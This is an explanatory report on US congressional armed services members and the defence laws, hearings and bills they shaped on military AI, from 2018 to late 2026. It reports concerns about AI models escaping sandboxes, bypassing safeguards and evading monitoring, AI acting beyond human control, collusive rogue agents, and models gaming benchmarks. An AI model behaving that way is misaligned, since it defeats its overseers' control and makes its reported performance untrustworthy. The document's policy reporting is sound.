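# Members of the US Armed Services Committees Who Have Led on Military AI Policy

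## What power do the armed services committees have over military AI?

The US Congress sets defence policy mainly through an annual law, the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Senate Armed Services Committee (SASC) and the House Armed Services Committee (HASC) draft it, and most federal law on military AI has passed through them. Since 2018 they have used the NDAA to set up an advisory commission on AI, order AI training for the armed forces, ban the Chinese company DeepSeek's products from the Pentagon, and require officials to plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks.

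Ten current and former members have led much of the committees' work on military AI: Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich, Joni Ernst and Jacky Rosen, and Representatives Elise Stefanik, Jim Langevin, Mike Gallagher, Seth Moulton, Rob Wittman and Ro Khanna. Committee members draft legislation that can create an office, forbid a purchase or require the Pentagon to explain its actions by a fixed date. They do not choose the AI models or decide which commander uses them.

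The NDAA matters so much because it passes every year. The *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, counts 64 consecutive fiscal years with an enacted defence authorisation, up to FY2025. FY2026 made it 65. Few other bills are so nearly certain to pass, so members with AI proposals try to add them to it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the FY2026 act alone.

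### How an idea becomes defence law

A member can introduce a stand-alone bill, which rarely passes by itself but gives the committees text to copy into the NDAA. For example, the training measures in the AI for the Armed Forces Act became sections 1751 and 594 of the FY2021 NDAA. A member can also, less publicly, ask a subcommittee chair to include language in the draft from the start. The Pentagon similarly sends the committees packages of legislative proposals, often with the president's budget request in February.

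After a round of hearings, each subcommittee chair produces a "mark", the first draft of the subcommittee's part of the bill. Members then debate and vote on amendments in a markup, first in subcommittee and then in the full committee. Language in the mark has an advantage over language proposed as an amendment, because it stays in the bill unless members vote to remove it.

HASC's full markup normally lasts twelve to twenty hours and is entirely open to the public, according to Thornberry (2021). SASC, by contrast, generally works in closed session and reports its text as a new bill that no one has formally introduced. Readers can therefore often trace a House provision to the member who offered it, but often cannot do the same for a Senate provision.

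On the House floor, a special rule determines which amendments members may offer. There can be hundreds, and the House adopts many of them in batches. The Senate relies on unanimous consent and may need 60 votes to end debate. According to the Congressional Research Service, senators worked around a crowded calendar for FY2025 by gathering 93 amendments into one package, which SASC's leaders said would form part of the basis for talks with the House.

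The House and Senate must then agree on identical text. The formal method is a conference committee drawn mainly from HASC and SASC, but for FY2022, FY2023 and FY2025 the leaders of HASC and SASC negotiated the text among themselves instead. This is probably the stage where the fewest people have the most influence. Negotiators can drop an AI provision that one chamber has passed, and neither chamber can amend a conference report once the negotiators have approved it.

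Party leaders can overrule the armed services committees' negotiators. Both chambers' FY2026 bills would have made the military's health insurance cover fertility treatment, and the armed services leaders had approved the provision in their talks. Speaker Mike Johnson removed it anyway, according to Roll Call's *Senate clears fiscal 2026 NDAA*. AI measures run the same risk when party leaders or the White House care about them. An attempt to use the FY2026 bill to override state AI laws was also dropped shortly before passage.

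The last step is the president's signature. The Senate passed the FY2026 compromise 77 to 20, and President Trump signed it on December 18, 2025. Congress can override a veto, as it did when Trump vetoed the FY2021 act, which contained the largest early batch of AI provisions.

### Statute, report language and money

Each committee usually publishes a report alongside its bill, and the report may direct a named official to do something by a certain date, such as brief the committee on a drone programme. A companion paper, also titled *Defense Primer* (2025), explains that this "directive report language" is not legally binding, though officials generally treat it as a mandate. They have good reason to, since the same committee will write the next year's bill. But an administration can decline a report's instruction without breaking the law, which it cannot do with a section of the act.

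Report language is also easier to get because members do not debate or amend the report on the floor. A member who announces having "secured" an AI measure in the NDAA may mean either bill text or report language, so it is worth checking which.

The NDAA authorises spending and recommends amounts, but the money itself comes from appropriations bills, which other committees write. The Senate's FY2027 version, as summarised in Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, would provide nearly $1.1 trillion. The armed services committees can therefore create a body that has no funding. The FY2026 NDAA did roughly this with its AI Futures Steering Committee, the group of senior officials who are to plan for AGI, which was given no dedicated staff or budget.

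### The subcommittees that handle AI

Three subcommittees do most of the drafting on AI. POPVOX's *Armed Services* lists Rounds as chair of the Senate Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Rosen as its ranking member, the senior member of the minority party. Ernst chairs the Senate Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, with Elissa Slotkin of Michigan as ranking member. In the House, Don Bacon of Nebraska chaired the Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation, with Khanna as ranking member, when the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, submitted a *Written Statement for the Record* to it in May 2026.

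No Senate subcommittee has formal responsibility for AI. The Armed Services Committee's *Subcommittees* page, which dates from the previous Congress, does not mention it in the remit of either Emerging Threats or Cybersecurity. Emerging Threats covers science and technology and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, while Cybersecurity covers cyber forces and the department's chief information officers. In practice, Cybersecurity has taken on more of the AI work. The committee's summary of the *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists the bill's main AI items under Cybersecurity, including a team to assess AI models and a security framework for AI purchases. Rounds and Rosen therefore have more control over AI policy than their titles suggest.

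The House was more deliberate. In February 2021, HASC's chairman, Adam Smith, and Langevin announced a new subcommittee whose remit explicitly included AI (Nelson, 2021). Langevin became its first chairman. Gallagher was chairman by July 2023, when the subcommittee, whose members included Khanna and Moulton, held a hearing on AI on the battlefield, *Man and Machine* (House Armed Services Committee, 2024).

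### What the chairs and ranking members control

The chair of the full committee also writes a mark, which covers matters outside the subcommittees' jurisdiction, including general defence policy and the Pentagon's organisation and procurement. AI procurement can easily end up there. The chair also sets the hearing schedule and leads the final negotiation. A ranking member has less formal power but sits in on that negotiation. The chair also has to take the ranking member's views into account because both committees like to pass their bills by large majorities. SASC, for example, sent its FY2026 bill to the floor by 26 votes to 1.

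| Years | Acts written | SASC chair / ranking member | HASC chair / ranking member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | FY2019 | John McCain, then Jim Inhofe / Jack Reed | Mac Thornberry / Adam Smith |
| 2019–20 | FY2020, FY2021 | Inhofe / Reed | Smith / Thornberry |
| 2021–22 | FY2022, FY2023 | Reed / Inhofe | Smith / Mike Rogers |
| 2023–24 | FY2024, FY2025 | Reed / Roger Wicker | Rogers / Smith |
| 2025–26 | FY2026 and the FY2027 bills | Wicker / Reed | Rogers / Smith |

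Some of these leaders had a clear influence on AI policy. McCain established the cybersecurity subcommittee in 2017, according to the Office of Senator Mike Rounds' *Rounds to Chair Armed Services Cybersecurity Subcommittee in 119th Congress*, and Rounds has been its top Republican ever since. Smith gave AI an established place in the House committee's work. Wicker and Reed together led work on the FY2026 Senate bill, which was the source of several of that year's AI sections. The roles of Inhofe, Thornberry and Rogers are harder to separate from the bills that passed under them.

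Democrats won both houses in November 2026, according to KIRO 7's *Election 2026* (2026), so they will take the committee chairs when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Smith wants the HASC chair back, Sampson (2026) reports in *Congressman calls for tougher Pentagon oversight in bid for committee chair*. Rogers has reached the six-year limit that House Republicans place on their committee leaders and will not ask for an exemption. *Mike Rogers will not 'pursue a waiver' to remain ranking Republican* (Yaffee, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't want the position."

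The change may not put AI higher on HASC's agenda. In the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Smith Statement on HASC Democrats' Priorities for the 120th Congress* (2026), Smith promised vigorous oversight of the Iran war, contracts, and military deployments in US cities, but did not mention AI. Still, scrutiny of contracts could well reach the Pentagon's AI suppliers.

### What Congress has enacted, FY2019 to FY2026

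The table gives the main AI provisions of each act. It leaves out a great many reports and pilot schemes.

| Act | Section | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| FY2019 | 238; 1051 | A senior Pentagon official to coordinate AI work; the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary advisory body |
| FY2020 | 256 | A strategy for educating service members about AI |
| FY2021 | 5101–5106; 1751 and 594 | A national AI research initiative across government; AI training measures that the NSCAI had recommended |
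| FY2022 | 226 | A review of where the Pentagon could use AI, with performance measures for adopting it |
| FY2023 | 1554 | A five-year plan for bringing AI into the military's cyber forces |
| FY2024 | 251 | A briefing to Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapons |
| FY2025 | 1066 | Yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons |
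| FY2026 | 1061; 1513; 1532–1535 | Notice of waivers of Directive 3000.09; security rules for AI contractors; a ban on DeepSeek and other covered foreign AI; a model-assessment team; test environments; the AI Futures Steering Committee |

Authorship is clearest for the earliest provision, the commission, which Stefanik had proposed in a 2018 bill. The FY2021 sections listed here came from bills that the Senate AI Caucus, an informal group of senators, counts among its successes. For FY2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee's own bill already contained the model-assessment team, the test environments and the security framework.

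In the early acts, Congress mostly set up offices and asked for studies, because lawmakers wanted someone in the Pentagon to be responsible for AI and wanted advice on what to do next. From FY2020 to FY2023, they worried that the military would adopt AI too slowly because it lacked trained people and clear targets. In the FY2024 and FY2025 acts, Congress asked the Pentagon to report what it was doing with autonomous weapons. In the FY2026 act, Congress began asking how the department would judge the models themselves and what it would do if they became far more capable.

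Section 1533 best illustrates this last step and its limits. It requires a team under the chief AI officer to write a standard method for assessing the Pentagon's AI models, covering performance, testing, security and compliance with ethical principles. The team has until June 2027 to finish the method and until January 2028 to apply it to the department's major AI systems. Basumallik and colleagues point out that developers release new frontier models many times a year, so the first assessments may well describe systems the Pentagon has already replaced.

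They also found a gap in the definition of a "major" system, which must have at least 500 users a year within the department and cannot still be in research or testing. A very powerful model used by a small, highly classified unit could therefore fall outside the required assessment, even though a mistake there would arguably do the most harm.

The section doesn't set a passing threshold either, which leaves the judgement to the department. There is a fair reason for this, since a threshold written into statute in 2025 would become outdated and Congress is slow to correct itself. But the department's leaders have made their preferences plain. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to weigh the security benefits of new rules for AI contractors against how much they would slow AI down. Three weeks after the act became law, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy memo containing the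 line "speed wins". Whether the Pentagon seriously weighs the two depends on members asking to see its analysis, through the briefings that several of these sections require and through hearings and letters.

The test environments in section 1534 are less contentious. These "sandboxes" are isolated computer systems where staff of any skill level can try AI tools without affecting live operations. The section does not settle how a tool that works in a sandbox moves into service.

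### The AI caucuses

Each chamber also has an AI caucus, an informal group of members that cannot hold a markup, report a bill or compel a witness. The caucuses are useful for getting members of different committees to agree on legislative text before any committee considers it.

Heinrich, a Democrat, and Rob Portman, an Ohio Republican, founded the Senate AI Caucus in 2019, and Rounds later replaced Portman as co-chair. Ernst and Rosen are listed as members. The caucus's *Artificial Intelligence Caucus* page credits the group with 15 bills that became law, which somewhat overstates its role, since others had to get the text through committee. The caucus has been important for Heinrich, who left SASC in early 2021, because it has let him keep working on military AI with a co-chair who still sits on the committee.

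The House group is older. John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican, launched it in 2017. It has had weaker ties to defence. Its 2023 co-chairs, Anna Eshoo and Michael McCaul, for example, did not sit on HASC. House members who wanted to legislate on military AI have mostly worked through the subcommittee.

### The ten members in December 2026

Four of the ten members lead their party on one of the three AI subcommittees in the current Congress, which ends in January 2027. Rounds won a third term in November, as the Associated Press' *Republican Mike Rounds wins reelection to U.S. Senate from South Dakota* (2026) reported, but he will no longer be in the majority.

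| Member | Committee and years | AI-related post | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mike Rounds (R) | SASC, since 2015 | Chairs Cybersecurity; co-chairs Senate AI Caucus | Senator, re-elected in November |
| Martin Heinrich (D) | SASC, 2013 to early 2021 | Founded and co-chairs Senate AI Caucus | Senator, no longer on SASC |
| Joni Ernst (R) | SASC, since 2015 | Chairs Emerging Threats and Capabilities | Senator; announced in 2025 that she would not run again |
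| Jacky Rosen (D) | SASC, since 2021 | Ranking member, Cybersecurity | Senator |
| Elise Stefanik (R) | HASC, from 2015 | Member of the cyber and innovation subcommittee; earlier chaired its forerunner | Representative; announced in 2025 that she would not run again |
| Jim Langevin (D) | HASC, until January 2023 | First chairman of the 2021 cyber subcommittee | Out of Congress |
| Mike Gallagher (R) | HASC, 2017 to April 2024 | Chaired the cyber and innovation subcommittee from 2023 | Out of Congress; joined the software company Palantir in 2024 |
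| Seth Moulton (D) | HASC, since 2015 | Ranking member, Strategic Forces, which covers nuclear weapons | Representative; announced a Senate run in 2025 |
| Rob Wittman (R) | HASC, since his first term (2007–08) | Vice-chairman of HASC; chairs Tactical Air and Land Forces | Representative |
| Ro Khanna (D) | HASC, since 2017 | Ranking member, cyber and innovation subcommittee | Representative |

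## Which senators have led on military AI, and what risks do they see?

Of the four senators, Rounds has done the most to add AI provisions to defence law, often with Heinrich as his Democratic partner. Ernst and Rosen have worked more on defence technology, small firms and cyber skills, with AI as one part of that work. All four want the military to use AI, but they differ in how much checking they want first and how much they have said about the risks.

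### Mike Rounds

Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, thinks the United States is in a race with China that it could lose. He made this case in March 2025 at his cybersecurity subcommittee's open hearing on AI in cyber operations. DeepSeek had released a strong model weeks earlier, and Rounds warned that without quick action "China will not be playing catch up. We will." The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), lists Rounds and Rosen as the only senators present.

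Rounds opposes a pause in AI development for the same reason. He told the first witness, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND, that "we can't slow down on the development of AI" because competitors would pull ahead. He then asked how the country could continue that development while staying aware of the dangers. Rounds had taken the same position at a hearing in April 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

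Mitre agreed that the US should stay in front, but his testimony also contained the best argument against leaving it there. He described five problems that AGI could create for national security:

- a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a cyberattack that disables an enemy's ability to strike back
- a broader shift in the balance of power towards the countries that adopt AGI best
- expert help for amateurs who want to build dangerous weapons
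- AI systems that act on their own, beyond human control
- instability caused by the race itself, including the temptation to strike first

The last of these is awkward for Rounds because going faster makes it worse. His case is strongest against a pause that only the United States observes, and weaker against a limit that both countries accept and can check. The hearing didn't really discuss whether such a limit is possible. The other two witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, which sell AI to governments, and both urged the Pentagon to adopt it faster.

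Rounds also asked how much a human should have to do before a weapon fires. He distinguished a person "in the loop", who makes the decision, from one "on the loop", who has armed the system and lets it respond, and one "over the loop", who does not engage at all. His examples included a ship in the Red Sea with less than a minute to stop an incoming missile. He also cited the war between Azerbaijan and Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh, where he said drones had picked out and attacked targets with no human in the loop.

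Dan Tadross of Scale AI replied that ships' automatic defences already work this way but follow very clear triggers. Although he wanted speed more than the other witnesses did, he thought an AI system doing the same job would need a good deal of testing before it could act autonomously, and retraining whenever conditions changed.

Rounds has generally preferred experiments and testing to licences as ways to regulate AI. In July 2025 he introduced a bill that would let financial firms try out AI under alternative rules agreed with their regulators. But he has not wanted Washington to block all other AI rules, and that same month he, Heinrich, Ernst and Rosen voted with the 99-to-1 majority to strike a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

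Rounds, Heinrich, Chuck Schumer of New York and Todd Young of Indiana won two AI security measures in the FY2024 NDAA. One set up a "bug bounty", which pays outsiders to find flaws in the large AI models that the Pentagon was bringing into its operations. The other ordered a study of weaknesses in military uses of AI. Both could help the Pentagon learn when a model is unsafe to rely on, though neither stops it from using the model.

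By October 2026 Rounds sounded more worried. He and Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, wrote to Jay Clayton, who heads the White House task force on superintelligence, and to the White House science office. In the letter, described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they refer to tens of thousands of incidents under examination in which AI models had been "escaping sandboxes, bypassing safeguards, evading monitoring" or taking other unexpected actions.

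The senators asked for faster work on federal safety standards and for enough money and expertise at the government's AI standards centre to keep up with new models. They also wanted federal laboratories and qualified outsiders to test advanced models for serious national security risks. These requests go well beyond asking the Pentagon to hurry. But companies can keep building while standards, tests and audits proceed, so the letter is consistent with what he said in 2025 about not slowing down.

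### From S. 2604 to the AI Futures Steering Committee

Rounds made his most distinctive proposal on AI risk four months after the hearing. On July 31, 2025, he introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a short Senate bill that would require the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on AGI by April 1, 2026. Section 1535 of the FY2026 NDAA, signed that December, very probably came from this bill, since it has the same deadline, the same leaders and an almost identical list of members.

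Under the law, the Pentagon's deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff jointly lead the committee. Other members include the second-ranking officers of the armed services, the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. These people control budgets, weapons programmes and intelligence, so they could act on what they learn, but they are also very busy.

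Somewhere between July and December the negotiators changed the job itself. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text, and the main differences are these:

| | S. 2604 | Section 1535 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
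| Definition of AGI | AI with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence "across most cognitive tasks" | None |
| Policy | No separate duty | A policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any existing system, and for reducing its risks |
| Strategy | Adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | Adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with technical guardrails too, and an assessment of whether humans can override it |
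| Resources | New funding tools, such as purchase commitments and loan guarantees | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

Both versions also require the committee to study where AI technology is heading, what US adversaries are doing with it, and how to defend against them. The enacted version, section 1535, is more cautious. Rounds's bill focused mainly on acquiring AGI before China does, while section 1535 also covers how commanders would keep control of it. Even so, the guardrails need only preserve "appropriate human decision making" "to the extent practical", which leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion.

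The policy duty covers any AI "more advanced than any existing" system, whether or not anyone calls it AGI, so dropping the definition matters less than it might seem. But "existing" is ambiguous. If it means existing in December 2025, the committee should already have a policy for models released since. If it means existing at the time of reading, the policy always concerns systems that don't exist yet. Without a definition, people may also choose their own. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025), which reported on the compromise text, used one from IBM under which AGI must match humans at any task, a higher bar than the one in Rounds's bill.

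Mitre had also told the subcommittee to prepare for contingencies, including a loss of control over an AI system. Neither text requires such a plan, though the committee could include one in its policy on reducing risks.

By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the committee had met. Basumallik and colleagues found nothing published by June 30 to show that the Pentagon had set it up, though they note that the law does not require an announcement. Stanley, who has a seat on the committee as chief AI officer, did not mention it in his written statement to the House six weeks after the April deadline. He did mention GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform with 1.2 million users, and the more than 60,000 AI agents deployed through it. The committee may still exist, and if it has followed the law since April, it should have met at least twice.

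Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on SASC, has publicly pressed the Pentagon on military AI. In March 2026, he wrote to Hegseth asking for a staff briefing within 60 days (Office of Senator Banks, *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon’s U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies*, 2026). Nearly all of his suggested questions concern China. He asked whether AI could become good enough at AI research to give one country a lasting lead, and whether the United States could detect advanced AI that China was developing in secret data centres. Answers to the second question would help with agreements to limit AI as well as with competition, because no such agreement could last long if either side could cheat undetected.

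The committee's report to Congress is due on January 31, 2027, and the Pentagon must publish the unclassified part. The report will be the first real test of whether senior officials took the work seriously or handed it to subordinates, a risk Basumallik and colleagues raise. The committee then continues until the end of 2027 with nothing more due, so its usefulness in those last eleven months will depend largely on whether members of Congress keep asking about it.

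### Martin Heinrich and the 2024 Senate roadmap

Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, worked on AI early. In 2019 he, Rob Portman and Brian Schatz of Hawaii proposed the Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which would have spent $2.2 billion over five years on federal AI research. Congress did not pass it in that form, but the FY2021 NDAA created a similar national AI initiative. Heinrich and Portman also wrote the AI for the Armed Forces Act, whose training measures went into the same NDAA.

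His later bills have had less to do with the military. The CREATE AI Act of 2023, which Rounds co-sponsored, would have given university researchers and small companies access to the computing power and data that only large firms can afford. The Commerce Committee approved it in 2024, but that Congress ended without enacting it. It was mainly a science bill, though it could also have helped safety, since outside researchers need computing power to examine powerful models.

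Heinrich did his most important work on AI risk with Schumer, Rounds and Young. In 2023 the four senators ran nine closed "insight forums" with company leaders, researchers and critics, including one on national security and one on long-term and catastrophic risks. In May 2024 they published *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, usually known as the Senate AI roadmap. It was a list of nonbinding suggestions to the Senate's committees.

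The roadmap proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research outside defence. On defence, it supported more use of AI in cyber operations and better career paths for technical staff. The four senators also asked committees to consider whether to write parts of the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons into law, or to require notice when the department develops or deploys such weapons. They noted that experts do not agree on what AGI is, and asked the committees to define it, estimate how likely it is and how dangerous it would be, and then design a policy based on that assessment.

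Congress partly adopted some of the roadmap's proposals. The FY2025 NDAA, passed seven months later, ordered yearly reports on lethal autonomous weapons, which is close to the notice the roadmap had suggested. S. 2604 supplied the missing definition of AGI, but the final FY2026 act removed it. Congress did not provide the $32 billion. Civil-society groups complained at the time that the roadmap was generous to industry and vague about rules, and the results so far support the complaint about vagueness more than the one about generosity.

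The roadmap remains the clearest statement of risk with Heinrich's name on it. Since January 2025 he has been the senior Democrat on the Energy and Natural Resources Committee, where his AI work has concerned electricity and research as much as weapons. That post could still matter for military AI because the committee oversees much of the Energy Department. Rounds and Cantwell want the government to test advanced models at sites that include the department's national laboratories, and two of the most important, Los Alamos and Sandia, are in Heinrich's state.

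### Joni Ernst

Ernst, an Iowa Republican, has focused mostly on how the Pentagon buys technology. Her clearest and earliest AI measure was the Senate version of Stefanik's bill to create the NSCAI, which she and Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada introduced in 2018.

Ernst has led her party on the Emerging Threats and Capabilities subcommittee since 2017. AI comes up constantly in the subcommittee's work on defence research, but usually as one technology among several. She also belongs to the cybersecurity subcommittee.

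As chair of the Small Business Committee, Ernst has spent more effort on SBIR and STTR, two programmes that give federal research money to small companies. Many new AI suppliers get their first Pentagon contract this way. Her INNOVATE Act of 2025 would have limited how much any one firm could collect over its lifetime, made small awards easier for newcomers to get, and offered up to $30 million to firms whose products the military was ready to use. It would also have tightened checks on applicants' links to China. Ernst and Ed Markey, the committee's senior Democrat, could not agree on terms, and Congress let both programmes lapse at the end of September 2025.

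The recurring risk in this work is that American money and inventions end up helping China. This concern is real, and AI firms are an obvious target. The risks of a model failing in combat or escaping its operators are different, and Ernst has not made either a main theme.

### Jacky Rosen

Rosen, a Nevada Democrat and former computer programmer, has been more direct about the risks. At the March 2025 hearing, her first as the subcommittee's ranking member, she said the military was working in "a new world without guardrails" and needed to proceed carefully while leaving room for new ideas. She noted that the Trump administration feared guardrails would slow innovation, and argued for both guardrails and benchmarks, comparing benchmarks to the tests that show whether a child is learning.

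When she asked how to write benchmarks into policy, Tadross said that models often score too high on public tests because they have been trained on the questions, and David Ferris of Cohere agreed that companies can game the tests. Both recommended private tests built for a particular military task. That makes sense, but Congress would then rely on results that outsiders can't easily repeat. Rosen asked whether "audit" would be a better word than "benchmark", and Ferris said no.

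She went further than Rounds on weapons. She told Ferris that if nobody stays in the loop, "people's lives are on the line". Later she asked why countries don't "just create a grand video game and save lives" if machines are to make the choices. She called this a philosophical question and did not expect an answer, but her point was that people would still be where the weapons land even if machines made the decisions.

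Most of her bills deal with skills. The Building Blocks of STEM Act, which became law in 2019, supports research on teaching science and computing to young children. Her Cyber Ready Workforce Act, which would fund cybersecurity apprenticeships, failed to pass in several successive Congresses. Neither is really an AI bill, though she told the 2025 hearing that adversaries could gain an advantage if the country does not close its gap in cyber and AI skills.

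Of Rosen's AI proposals, the ban on DeepSeek comes closest to current law. In February 2025 she, Jon Husted of Ohio and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska introduced a bill to keep the company's products off federal government devices, and the FY2026 NDAA imposed a ban at the Pentagon. Several other members wanted much the same ban, so she can claim only part of the credit.

### Extreme risks and the antitrust exemption

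Two proposals from outside this group of four deal more directly with catastrophe. In April 2024 Jack Reed, then SASC's chairman, published a framework on extreme AI risks with Mitt Romney of Utah, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Angus King of Maine. They worried that AI could help someone make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons.

Their rules would have applied only to models that were trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and were either general-purpose or meant for a dangerous field such as bioengineering. A federal body would have overseen the sale of the hardware needed to build these models, required developers to report on their work, and licensed finished models before release. A bill based on the framework followed in December 2024, with Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire as a fifth sponsor. It expired when that Congress ended a few weeks later.

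This was much stronger control than anything Rounds has proposed, because the government could have refused a licence. Its weak point was the computing threshold. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a growing number of dangerous models will fall below a fixed threshold each year unless someone keeps lowering it.

The second proposal would make it easier for AI companies to agree to slow down. Competitors who agree to delay a product risk breaking antitrust law, even if they do so because the product is dangerous. In July 2026 Adam Schiff, a California Democrat who is not on SASC, filed an amendment to the Senate's FY2027 defence bill, with Banks as co-sponsor. The amendment would protect companies that share information about serious AI risks in good faith (Congressional Record, 2026). It would also protect agreements to delay or limit the training,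 testing or release of AI, if the companies first notify the attorney general in writing.

The list of risks covers weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, theft by hostile countries, and AI that evades the people responsible for it or improves itself in dangerous ways. A company relying on the exemption would have to prove in court that safety was its only purpose, and the attorney general could ask a judge to stop an agreement made in bad faith.

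However, the explicit warning that the exemption does not permit price-fixing or dividing up markets covers information sharing but leaves out agreements on delay, where leading firms might be most tempted to protect themselves from rivals. The notices would also be secret, so customers and smaller competitors would have trouble spotting abuse.

Schiff (2026) has since warned, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, of developers losing control of "rogue collusive AI agents" and backed independent monitors inside AI companies. Banks's March letter focused on competition with China. Both senators can support the same text because it lets companies decide whether to pause, so an American firm that fears falling behind can carry on.

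It is unclear whether the exemption in Schiff's amendment will become law. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year. Congress had still not finished the FY2027 act in early December.

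## Which representatives have led on military AI, and what risks do they see?

Of the six representatives, Stefanik has had the most lasting effect on the law, because the commission she proposed in 2018 gave Congress ideas for years. Moulton has said the most about the dangers of AI weapons. By the end of January 2027, four of the six will have left Congress, so most of this work will pass to other members.

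### Elise Stefanik and the AI commission

Stefanik, a New York Republican, chaired HASC's Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities when she introduced a bill in March 2018 to create the NSCAI. She called American leadership in AI "critical to our national security" and important for the wider economy, according to FedScoop's *Stefanik bill calls for commission to study AI’s national security benefits*. The commission would study the country's competitiveness, research and workforce, along with the risks of AI.

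Stefanik's bill had eight cosponsors, five Republicans and three Democrats, but it never left committee (ProPublica, *National Security Commission Artificial Intelligence Act of 2018*, 2018). Her idea still became law in August 2018, as section 1051 of the FY2019 NDAA. She had proposed a yearlong commission (Doubleday, *Stefanik aims to establish military-focused AI commission*, 2018) with 11 members (The Next Web, *Proposed GOP bill seeks to educate Trump on AI*, 2018). The NDAA provided for 15 members, and the commission worked until October 2021.

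Congressional leaders and committee heads chose 12 of the commissioners, and the defence and commerce secretaries chose the other three. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the group, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice-chairman. Other members held senior jobs at Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. They knew the technology well, but their employers stood to gain if the government bought more of it. The commission met mostly in private until a privacy group sued and a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to open its meetings.

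The NSCAI published its first recommendations in early 2020, in time for Congress to use some of them in the FY2021 NDAA. Its final report, published in March 2021, warned that the United States was unprepared to compete with China in AI and urged the Pentagon to be ready to use AI throughout its work by 2025. In their 2024 roadmap, Heinrich and his colleagues proposed spending $32 billion a year on non-defence research, a figure they took from this report.

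The commission opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. Its members thought Russia and China would probably break a ban and nobody had a reliable way to catch them. But they wanted the United States to state publicly that only a human may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same.

The share of these recommendations that Congress enacted is hard to count, because many sections of the NDAA adopt part of a recommendation or order a study of it. Congress enacted the training measures and allowed the Pentagon to form a steering committee on emerging technology, a forerunner of the one now meant to plan for AGI. It also funded new American chip factories in 2022, as the commission had urged. It never created the digital service academy the commission wanted, a university to train technologists for government jobs.

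Stefanik's statements from 2018 are mostly about staying ahead in AI. The Washington Examiner's *House lawmaker pitches new AI commission to brief Trump* (2018) described her bill as a response to growing security threats from AI and noted that China was already embracing the technology. Her most useful contribution on risk may have been to the commission's mandate, which required it to examine how military AI could affect the laws of war and escalate conflicts.

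### Jim Langevin

Langevin, of Rhode Island, was the senior Democrat on Stefanik's subcommittee in 2018. After Democrats won the House, he became chairman in 2019 and Stefanik became the ranking member. He chaired the subcommittee and then its successor until he retired in January 2023. The commission's advice therefore went to a chairman who already knew the subject and a ranking member who had proposed the commission. In September 2020, the subcommittee held a hearing on the commission's early recommendations.

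Langevin also served on the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which the FY2019 NDAA created to study how to defend the country against cyberattacks. Gallagher co-chaired it with Senator Angus King. As the final FY2021 NDAA neared passage, FDD (2020), a Washington research group, counted 25 of the commission's 52 legislative recommendations in the bill. One of these provisions created a national cyber director in the White House, a post Langevin had proposed in a House bill.

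That is an unusually high rate for an advisory commission, probably because four of the commissioners were sitting members of Congress who could bring their own recommendations to a markup. The AI commission had no sitting members of Congress and relied on legislators such as Langevin and Stefanik to do this.

*National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*, listed in AGORA, requires the Pentagon to tell the armed services committees how it is responding to the AI commission's recommendations, what it is doing about them and how much it is spending on each activity. The Pentagon can still reject a recommendation, but members can check its response, which makes it harder to ignore the commission's advice quietly.

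For most of his career, Langevin worked on protecting computer networks, including those that run the power grid, from attack. AI makes such attacks easier but also helps defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, so his cyber work is probably more relevant to AI today than when he retired.

### Seth Moulton and the Future of Defense Task Force

Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat and former Marine, has argued since 2020 that the military is too slow to use AI and that governments are too slow to limit it. He first made the case at length as co-chair of HASC's Future of Defense Task Force. His Republican co-chair was Jim Banks, now a senator on SASC. Elissa Slotkin, now also on SASC, was one of the other six members.

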